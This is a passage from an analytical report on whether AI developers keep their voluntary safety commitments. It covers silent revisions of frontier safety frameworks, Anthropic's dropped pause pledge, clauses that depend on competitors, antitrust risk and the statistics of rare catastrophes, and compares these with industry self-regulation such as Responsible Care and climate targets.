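The signatories of the 2023 White House commitments included some of the world's best-known companies and a few that most consumers have never heard of, so the two groups can be compared. The scores described earlier rest on 480 judgments by Wang and colleagues, one for each company on each indicator. Two researchers made each judgment independently and justified it with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team then discussed the rest. Vague wording in the commitments was a major cause of disagreement. The team did not use leaks or press reports.

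The overall average was 53 percent (52 percent in the published abstract), but the six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent and the other ten companies 41 percent. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, while those that signed that September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the July signers' business better.

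Inflection was the only company in the July group that did not belong to the Forum, and it scored 37 percent, below the September average. A single company is weak evidence, but its score suggests that signing early mattered less than being a leading developer.

The more prominent companies scored much higher. But the scores measure published evidence, and prominent companies are likely to publish more regardless of what they do in private, because they have more staff to write reports and more journalists asking for them. The higher scores could therefore equally well mean that prominent companies keep more of their promises or that they document more of what they do.

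The security of model weights, with its average of 17 percent, is the clearest case, because a company has good reasons not to describe its defences to potential thieves. (The average is 22.9 percent elsewhere in the paper. The difference comes from Palantir, which has a zero in the text and 100 percent in the table of scores.)

Public evidence can also make a company look better than it is. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated sound and images, many because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for steps that fitted a commitment even when the company's other actions worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

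Every company published information about what its models can do, which is also good advertising. Among the eight companies that made audio or image models, the average score for marking their output was 84 percent, higher than for any other commitment, and outsiders can often check for these marks themselves. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of sharing non-public information with the government. Companies could get scores like these either by keeping only the promises that others can check, or by keeping all their promises equally and disclosing only what is harmless or flattering.

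### Social media platforms and banks

Outsiders could better test whether visible companies comply more by measuring their conduct directly and repeatedly, as they have done in social media. In May 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed a voluntary code on illegal hate speech with the European Commission. The most important of their 12 commitments was to review most user reports within 24 hours and remove the illegal posts, according to *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (2025). Eight more companies joined later.

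The Commission added monitoring to give the companies an incentive to comply. Organisations in different EU countries used a common method to report posts to the platforms and record what happened. The seven rounds of monitoring between December 2016 and November 2022 provided repeated measurements of whether members did what they had promised, which Responsible Care lacked.

The share of reported posts that the companies removed rose from 28 percent in the first round to 71 percent in 2020. Besides monitoring, the companies faced pressure from a 2017 German law that threatened platforms with large fines for leaving illegal posts online. The share of reports they reviewed within 24 hours then fell from 90.4 percent in 2020 to 81 percent in 2021 and 64.4 percent in 2022, according to the European Commission's *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022). The removal rate fell to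 63.6 percent.

New members with lower standards could have dragged down the average, as in the hypothetical code with seven founders and nine late joiners. The removal rates for individual platforms, from the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2021) and the 2022 edition of the same factsheet, suggest that this was not the main reason:

| Platform | Reported posts removed, 2021 | Reported posts removed, 2022 |
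|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 70.2% | 69.1% |
| Instagram | 66.2% | 58.4% |
| TikTok | 80.1% | 60.2% |
| Twitter | 49.8% | 45.4% |
| YouTube | 58.8% | 90.4% |

Four of the five platforms removed a smaller share of reported posts in 2022 than in 2021, including two of the code's founders, Facebook and Twitter, whose declines were small. YouTube's rate rose by more than 30 percentage points after falling the year before. Such large swings may partly reflect which posts the organisations happened to report. Platforms are also right to leave legal posts online, so a lower removal rate does not always mean worse compliance.

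The slower reviews are harder to explain away, and are a fairly clear case of compliance decay in an industry with a few very famous companies and regular outside monitoring. The decline took place above the minimum that the companies had promised. An average of 64.4 percent is still a majority, so the group as a whole could get much slower without breaking the letter of the code. Publishing the results may have encouraged the companies to do more than they had promised for several years, but without a penalty it did not keep them at that level.

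The Net-Zero Banking Alliance is a more dramatic example. Banks founded it in 2021 with United Nations support and promised to bring their lending into line with net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. It grew to more than 100 members, but a few huge banks gave it much of its influence. The six largest American banks all left between early December 2024 and early January 2025. Republican politicians had been accusing such alliances of breaking antitrust law by colluding against fossil fuel companies, and Donald Trump had just won the presidential election. The remaining members loosened the alliance's main climate requirement in April 2025 and voted that October to end it as a membership organisation.

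Newspapers named the banks that left, so detecting the departures required no auditor. In the terms of the repeated game, *p* was close to 1, but the banks evidently thought they had more to gain by leaving. Each departure probably also made the next one easier, because the second or third bank to leave attracts less criticism than the first. Several banks said they would keep their own climate targets, so leaving is not quite the same as breaking a promise. Still, the episode is a warning for AI pledges. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggested that utilities stayed in the Climate Challenge partly because leaving would have attracted attention. That deterrent disappears when several prominent members leave within weeks of one another, and if the government is hostile to the pledge, the attention may become pressure to leave.

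### A standards body without a regulator

Leading AI companies seem to recognise that public scrutiny is not enough to make them keep their promises. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The body would write common rules for pre-release tests and incident reports, and decide how independent auditors qualify. Li's Chinese-language account, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic push to set up an AI safety organisation* (2026), adds that it would specify how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they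 have already made.

This could make broken promises much easier to detect. Certified auditors who apply the same standards could check compliance that outsiders cannot see, and common definitions would make it harder for a company to claim falsely that it had complied. Other proposals from the same month would go further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" to AI companies, and Elon Musk called for competitors to test one another's models before release, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Competitors have the expertise to find problems and a commercial reason to look for them, although companies may be reluctant to give them access.

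The new body's weak point is enforcement. The companies modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. But US law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the business, and a federal agency supervises it. The AI body would have no government oversight, and its founders have not set out any enforcement powers. In Rubio-Licht's article, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, argues that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. She thinks that, among other things, companies must be required to fix the problems testers find. Without such a rule, the new body would make breaches more likely to be detected but hardly more likely to have consequences.

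The founders had hoped for a body with federal oversight, but according to Li, a draft executive order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new AI regulation. This is a drawback of having only a few large companies. In an industry with hundreds of companies, two chief executives could probably not have blocked a regulator, but each of the main AI companies has a great deal of influence over its own rules. The founders also do not expect to include Meta or most developers of open-source models in the first round of evaluations, though this could change if those companies' models become capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that the three founders could write standards that keep smaller competitors out.

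Even if the founders wanted to punish a member, the law might stop them. Barnett and King note that antitrust law often prevents industry bodies from controlling and sanctioning their members, which is one reason Responsible Care had to rely on peer pressure. Antitrust law is meant to stop a few large companies from making agreements that hurt their customers, and a few AI developers that agree on how fast to release products can look much like a cartel.

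Four subscribers to AI services made this argument on September 18, 2026, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying customers. Huamani reports that they accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Much of their case concerns September 12, when Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together and put more effort into safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

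Public statements of support fall short of a binding agreement, and common standards for testing are easier to defend than a common speed limit. The suit may therefore fail, or leave most safety cooperation untouched. But the legal risk could discourage companies from making firm commitments to one another. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies. According to Li, the White House had told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved.

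This legal risk falls more heavily on raising standards than on lowering them. A company that tightens its rules alone may lose ground to its competitors, so it wants an assurance that they will do the same, and seeking that assurance exposes it to a lawsuit. Loosening requires no such assurance. Once one company relaxes its rules, each of the others has a commercial reason to follow, and they can do so without communicating.

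## What does compliance mean when the promise is vague and the company can rewrite it?

The trade association wrote Responsible Care's codes for all its members, so a chemical company could ignore a practice it found too expensive but could not remove it from the codes.

AI developers have much more control over what they promise than companies did under the older codes. Each developer writes its own safety framework, decides what the wording means and can amend it later. Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is typical. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, propose changes, and the board approves them. The officer also makes the judgement calls about how to interpret the policy. The closest precedent among the older codes is the Climate Challenge, in which each utility set its own target.

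A company that can rewrite its own promise can loosen it instead of breaking it, so whether the company has complied depends on which version it is judged against.

### Scoring one company against two texts

Suppose a company publishes a framework with 100 promises and revises it two years later, leaving 60 promises unchanged, loosening 30 and dropping 10. An auditor finds that the company keeps 54 of the 60 unchanged promises. It also keeps all 30 loosened promises as revised, but no longer meets the original version of any of them. It has stopped doing what the 10 dropped promises required.

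| Promises | Number | Kept as first written | Kept as now written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60 | 54 | 54 |
| Loosened | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Dropped | 10 | 0 | No longer in the text |
| Total | 100 | 54 of 100 (54%) | 84 of 90 (93%) |

Adherence is 93 percent measured against the current text and 54 percent measured against the original. The company could truthfully advertise the 93 percent figure.

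The choice of text can even reverse the trend. If the company kept 80 of its 100 promises in the first year, its score rose from 80 to 93 percent against the current text but fell from 80 to 54 percent against the original. A researcher who always used the latest version would mistake a sharp fall in compliance for improvement. Similarly, Zhu (2026) writes in *Silent Revision* that an auditor who works only from the current text "inherits every silent change as the new baseline."

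The original text is not always the better standard, however. A company may have promised in 2023 to run a particular test that every new model now passes easily. If it switches to a harder test, someone reading the original text literally would count that as a broken promise. Scores against the original text also ignore anything the company has added since. They are most useful for checking whether people who relied on that text got what they expected. Wang and colleagues did not have to choose between versions when they scored the White House commitments, because no signatory could rewrite that text alone.

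### Promises too vague to break

Both scores assume that an auditor can tell whether the company kept each promise, but often nobody can. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent.

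All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without conditions that an outsider could measure. Most also used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions such as pausing development, and often did not make clear who had the final say. A company that promises only that it "may consider" a pause keeps its promise whether or not it pauses, so it doesn't need to rewrite the promise to stay compliant.

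Some of this vagueness is hard to avoid, because methods for measuring these risks are still new. But a company that matched the best practice among its competitors on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap between best practice and the median was largest for governance, at 75 percent against 20. Appointing a risk officer or involving internal auditors requires no new science, yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

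These scores rate documents, and a company with a vague framework may still be careful in practice. The standard is also demanding, and three of the study's six authors, Malcolm Murray, Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos, helped write the risk management proposal on which the criteria are based. But anyone can read the quoted wording, and it supports the main complaint even if one rejects the percentages.

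AI pledges and older codes such as Responsible Care are both vague, but some AI developers have also made their pledges vaguer when they became inconvenient, which chemical companies could not do with their code. Google DeepMind once defined one of its capability thresholds as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates." In the next version, it compared progress only with "historical rates" and left out the figure. In another example that Zhu collected, the wording about updates to a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) changed from "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary."

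Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. They warned, however, that outsiders cannot easily tell a retreat from a sensible adaptation unless companies publish a record of their changes.

### What companies disclose about their revisions

Zhu studied how complete those records are by looking for silent revisions, which are material changes to a commitment that the company did not identify in its own account of the revision. Zhu collected the published versions of the same twelve developers' frameworks, except three versions that could no longer be retrieved, and every changelog, announcement or marked-up copy in which a company explained its changes. Seven companies had published at least two versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and coded 710 commitments, including new ones.

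A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" was therefore material, but rephrasing a sentence without changing its meaning was not. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

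Companies published an account of eight of the twelve revisions. The other four were all by xAI, which published none. The eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which the companies fully announced 140, partly announced 134, and did not mention 118. In a partial announcement, the company usually named a type of commitment without saying what had happened to it. For instance, Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and changed this to at least every twelve months. Its changelog said only that it was adjusting the timing to fit its regulatory obligations.

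The silent revision rate is 64 percent if partly announced changes count as silent, and 30 percent if they do not. In one fully silent change, OpenAI dropped its promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. Only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation remained in the next version, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned the change.

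Of 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, 230 (75 percent) weakened a commitment by loosening it, removing it or moving it out of the framework's commitments, usually to another document. On the strict standard, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient standard, the figures were nearly equal, at 33 and 30 percent. Companies apparently mentioned the two kinds of change about equally often, but were less likely to make the direction clear when they had weakened a commitment.

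Zhu argues that this fits decoupling, the gap between policy and practice, better than it fits oversight. If the people who write changelogs were losing track of details, they should lose track of improvements just as often. But Zhu does not claim that anyone hid the changes on purpose. Staff may just be proud of what they added and write more about it.

The 75 percent figure makes the changes look worse than they were, because it leaves out 173 entirely new commitments. With those included, slightly under half of all material changes were weakenings. Zhu counted changes that went in both directions as weakenings, and without them the 75 percent figure falls to 70 percent. The count also treats all commitments as equal, although a promise to halt a dangerous model matters far more than a promise to hold a meeting.

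The study has other limits. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases alone. The other coders were all versions of Claude, a language model made by one of the companies in the study. Agreement between Zhu and two of these models on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent was only moderate, at about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent, so the strict figure is safer to cite. Nobody has made the same measurement in another industry, so it is unclear whether 64 percent is unusually high.

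Companies can easily make their revisions visible by publishing a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every change to the text. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions. Zhu traced one of them in full and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while the company's written summaries left two of the five unclear. Laws in California and the European Union now require companies to explain their revisions, but not to list each change.

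### Anthropic's pause commitment

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, is the best-known case of a frontier developer loosening its own promise. It was the policy's largest revision, and Anthropic did not publish a marked-up comparison with the previous version.

In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safety measures could not keep up. It began to qualify this commitment well before 2026. In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic wrote that if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels," for example with simpler measures that gave the same assurance. In the changelog, the company said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy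 models without adequate safeguards, and Zhu classified the change as silent.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model. The company argued that so few people could do this that the change hardly affected the risk. That may be right, but Anthropic weakened the standard in the same month it first had to apply it to a model.

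Version 3.0 removed the remaining promises to pause unilaterally if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptably low. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promised to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but made stronger security against theft by governments a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic must now also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments."

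Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced the new version. First, it had found capability thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had done less than it had hoped. Third, one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed for more capable models. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards so that compliance was easy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

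Competition was behind much of this. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that the old promises were distorting Anthropic's risk assessments. If staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have to stop development for years, with little obvious benefit to the public. Staff were therefore under enormous pressure to conclude that it had not. Karnofsky doesn't think this pressure led to any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove it.

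If this is right, a strict promise can undermine the evidence needed to enforce it. A company that would lose a lot from an alarming test result has a reason to doubt the result. If it does, the condition for a pause never seems to arise, and outsiders see perfect compliance. But the same argument could justify dropping almost any promise that is hard to keep. Another way to protect the evidence is to let an outside body decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic took a small step in this direction by requiring external review of Risk Reports, but only when a report covers extremely capable models and the company has cut important information from the public version.

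Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and think admitting this is better than keeping a promise the company would not honour. They also value the Risk Reports, because these cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they worry that the company is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without becoming more open. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, which they compare to grading its own homework.

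They also report that some people have lost trust in the company. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so it did not break its rules by changing them. But as Karnofsky acknowledges, it had let people believe that the promise to pause was binding. Anyone who joined the company or argued against regulation because of that belief relied on a binding commitment that did not exist.

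Anthropic explained the main change openly and at length, but the rest of the revision was not easy to follow. Zhu found 86 material changes in version 3.0, of which 56 weakened, removed or moved an existing commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 introduced something new. On the strict standard, 58 were silent. The company did not mention 27 of them at all, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

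Nine months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models anyway. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei announced the pause on November 30, 2026, so that safety and security measures could keep up. A company can evidently behave more cautiously than its promises require. The pause also had commercial attractions, or at least no obvious cost to investors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, at a time of growing criticism from AI safety advocates. The old pledge also covered training, whereas this pause applies to release. Because Anthropic had not committed to pausing, competitors and governments have less basis for predicting what it will do next time.

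### Promises that depend on competitors

Several developers have promised safeguards on the condition that their competitors use them too. When METR proposed the frameworks in 2023, it already suggested that a company might continue to build more powerful models if others were doing so recklessly and it had no other way to stop them. But METR wanted the company to tell its staff, its board and the authorities explicitly that it was using this exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

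Anthropic's first version had a narrow exception of this kind, for an "extreme emergency" such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the company broadened it in the second version so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. OpenAI's second framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it decide whether to deploy a model partly by considering how much risk the model adds to the risk from competitors' models.

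These clauses have a sensible rationale. A careful company may do little good by withholding a dangerous capability that a careless one already offers. A clause might also deter a company from being the first to cut corners, because its competitors could quickly do the same and remove its advantage.

But a promise that depends on every competitor's restraint is much less reliable than any one competitor. Suppose a company has five competitors, each with a 5 percent chance in a given year of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. With ten competitors, it is about 40 percent. In practice, the chances are probably not independent, because one release lets every company whose promise depends on its competitors relax its safeguards, and each company that does so gives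 the others another reason to follow. All of them could end up with weaker safeguards while complying fully with their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues likewise warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could lead to a collective weakening of standards.

A developer that has signed nothing and has no framework can still trigger the clause, and it may not mind if other companies then relax their commitments. Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity.

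Anthropic reversed its own clause in version 3.0. Instead of starting from strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors did not match them, it now starts from weaker ones and promises to raise them in certain circumstances. If it has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such an argument, it will match their overall level of protection, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so but will not necessarily delay.

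The two designs differ most when nobody knows what competitors are doing. The old clause required Anthropic to keep its strong safeguards unless it could show that others were falling short, while the new one lets it keep weaker safeguards unless it has strong evidence that others are doing well. Anthropic expects to often lack the information to be sure. Since companies rarely let competitors inspect their safeguards, the new clause may seldom require the stronger ones.

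The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) suggests that such retreats are common. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold, and that some had made these pledges depend on competitors. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

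The panel is not neutral. Axios notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that prominent panel members such as Stuart Russell and David Krueger share its concerns. This matters more for the grades than for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the frameworks. The statement that these changes "undermined safety frameworks across the board" also calls for caution, because the report's summary attributes it to the reviewers collectively, while the detailed findings attribute it to one reviewer, who was writing about Anthropic. The panel still gave Anthropic, which had made the most famous retreat, a B-minus for its safety framework, the highest grade of any company.

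### When revision is learning

Karnofsky objects to treating every loosened promise as a failure. The first frameworks tried to set rules for technology that did not yet exist, so it would be surprising if the companies got them right. If critics punish companies for correcting mistakes, companies will either keep bad rules or promise less from the start. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had known how hard it would be to revise.

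Some corrections look reasonable. Anthropic originally had to reassess its models after every three months of accumulated improvements, but later extended the interval to six months. It explained that the shorter interval had made teams favour frequent tests over better ones. Judged against the original text, the change is a weakening, although it may have made the tests more useful.

In three of the twelve revisions Zhu studied, companies strengthened more existing commitments than they weakened. The table compares these three with Anthropic's version 3.0.

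| Revision | Existing commitments weakened, removed or moved | Existing commitments strengthened | New commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |

These revisions show that a company can improve a promise by rewriting it, and can do so faster than a trade association that has to consult more than 100 members. But even these revisions need a close reading. When Meta added 57 commitments, it also changed its response to a high-risk model from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations". Meta announced this openly and still requires strong evidence that the mitigations work, but the change may matter more than a dozen of the additions. Google DeepMind's account of its revision made eight of the ten strengthenings clear,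 but none of the six weakenings.

When a company changes a safety rule, the timing and the replacement help show whether it has learned something or is retreating from its promise. A company that has learned something can usually explain what was wrong with the old rule and replace it with one that serves the same purpose. If it loosens a rule just before the rule would become burdensome, without such a replacement, it is more likely avoiding the burden. Version 3.0 is hard to classify by this test. Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with reports and goals, which could make the risks more visible but would not stop a dangerous model. It made the change before reaching the higher thresholds, but Karnofsky writes that its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years. Karnofsky defends the timing by arguing that waiting until the last moment would have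 looked much worse.

A company can also make its revisions easier to judge by keeping its old promises public. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives the earlier wording of Roadmap goals that the company has completed or significantly modified. One goal was to develop an internal method that was at least as good at finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards as the outsiders it pays to look for them. The target date was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic reported that it finished in October 2026. Readers still have to rely on Anthropic's account of the result, but they can see exactly what it had promised and by when.

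### Corporate climate targets

Companies in many industries have set climate targets in much the same way. Each chooses its own target, reports its own progress and can quietly stop mentioning the target if it becomes awkward. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, Nature Climate Change, 2025) examined 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. Of these, 633 (61 percent) met their targets and 88 (8 percent) missed them. The other 320 (31 percent) stopped reporting on their targets and never disclosed the outcome.

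Of the companies that disclosed an outcome, 88 percent had met their targets, but only 61 percent of all the companies that set a target are known to have met it. The gap is smaller than in the example of the 100 promises, but it has a similar cause, which is that promises that disappear no longer count as failures. The 61 percent is a minimum, because some of the 320 companies may have met their targets or replaced them with better ones.

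Jiang, Kim and Lu found no significant reaction in share prices, press coverage, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals when companies missed their targets. But companies had received better press and higher environmental ratings when they announced the targets. Companies therefore benefit from promising a great deal and have little reason to follow through, as they would under a code that nobody checks.

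Frontier developers are under closer scrutiny than most of those companies. News outlets reported Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge as soon as the company published version 3.0, so Anthropic could not have dropped it unnoticed. Having few, famous companies is an advantage here, but the scrutiny mostly protects their best-known promises. Lesser ones, such as OpenAI's promise of access for outside researchers, can disappear with few people noticing. These promises are also harder to trace than climate targets. An emissions target has a number and a date, so researchers could draw up a list in 2020 and see which ones were missing. Many promises in safety frameworks have neither, so a later researcher may have nothing to count when a company weakens one.

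## Can adherence be judged when the harm is a catastrophe that has not happened?

Anyone with the right data can compare a company's emissions with its climate target. AI safety frameworks are mainly promises to prevent catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic or AI agents that escape human control, and no such catastrophe has happened yet. Judged only by whether a catastrophe has occurred, a company that follows its framework carefully has the same record so far as one that ignores it.

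Researchers who studied Responsible Care did not have this problem, because they had data on tens of thousands of emissions measurements and several hundred serious accidents. Such accidents were rare at any one plant, but there were enough plants to test whether members had fewer accidents than other companies.

### What three quiet years can show

Suppose six frontier developers operate for three years without a catastrophe. That makes 18 firm-years, a firm-year being one company observed for one year. If each company has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in any year, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)¹⁸. To see how large *p* could plausibly be, one can look for the value at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

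(1 − *p*)¹⁸ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/18) ≈ 0.153

The clean record puts the 95 percent upper bound on each company's yearly risk of catastrophe at about 15 percent, but it gives little evidence of how far below that the risk is. Nobody would accept even a 5 percent yearly risk from a single company, yet if every company carried that risk, there would still be a 40 percent chance of no catastrophe in the three years.

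| Yearly risk per company | Chance of no catastrophe in 18 firm-years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 91% |
| 1% | 83% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 15.3% | 5% |

The record is also a poor test of whether pledges work. A pledge that halved each company's risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would be a great success, but it would raise the chance of a clean record only from 83 to 91 percent. The six companies would need about 50 years without a catastrophe to bring the upper bound below 1 percent. By contrast, the main study of accidents under Responsible Care had 23,780 plant-years of data. If there had been no accidents, the same calculation would give an upper bound of about 0.013 percent.

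The upper bound of 15 percent is probably too low, because the calculation assumes that the risk is constant and that the companies are independent. Models are much more capable in 2026 than they were in 2023, so the absence of a catastrophe in 2023 is weak evidence about 2027. The companies also build their models in similar ways and may overlook the same risks. In the extreme case where either all six have a catastrophe in a given year or none does, there are only three independent observations, and the upper bound rises to 63 percent.

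### Fewer accidents, more pollution

The closest precedent is research on serious accidents at chemical plants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3 percent. The same two researchers had found that membership made pollution worse.

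The finding that the programme reduced accidents is less solid than it sounds, because it depends on an estimate of how dangerous members' plants would have been without it. The data included 304 accidents, each of which killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had accidents more often, in 1.59 percent of plant-years compared with 1.12 percent at other plants, as Finger and Gamper-Rabindran reported in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides on the study.

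To make this estimate, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran again used an instrument for the decision to join. The law required companies to control certain hazardous air pollutants. If these made up a large share of a company's emissions, it already had to do much of what Responsible Care required on pollution, so joining took less extra work and brought good publicity. The equipment that burns or absorbs these pollutants does little to prevent falls or explosions, so it should not affect accidents directly.

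On this basis, the model implied that members' plants would have had accidents in 4.31 percent of plant-years without the programme. That is almost four times the rate at non-members' plants, and it is hard to believe that members' plants were so much more dangerous. For a narrower group of accidents, those involving chemical processes or breaches of rules related to the codes, the implied rate was 6.70 percent. This cannot be right as it stands, because the total includes these accidents. The effects were also significant only at the 10 percent level, rather than the usual 5 percent, and there was no significant effect on fatal accidents.

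Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also simply matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme. This method estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, less than a quarter of the main estimate, though they calculated that even this would save $180 million a year. Responsible Care probably did reduce accidents, but the 69.3 percent figure is unreliable.

Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory for its members in 2005. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) compared accidents at members' facilities and others before and after the change, using data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

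Even this many facilities may be too few to reveal a moderate effect. An earlier version of the work, Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014), used a larger sample of 1,460 facilities, which had only 150 accidents in 16 years. About 37 percent of these happened at members' facilities, or between three and four a year. If certification had prevented a quarter of those, the difference would have been less than one accident a year. Members had no accidents in 2004, the year before certification became compulsory, or in 2009, which gives an idea of how much the numbers varied by chance.

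The 2014 version also has perhaps the best evidence that Responsible Care became less effective over time. Li and colleagues ran a model similar to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's on data from 1995 to 2010 and found that membership no longer had a significant effect on accidents. They suggest that the programme may have worked only in its early years and for early members, or that other companies had caught up. Only the first explanation would mean that the programme became less effective for its members. If other companies caught up by copying members' safety practices, the code succeeded in a way that comparing members with non-members would not show.

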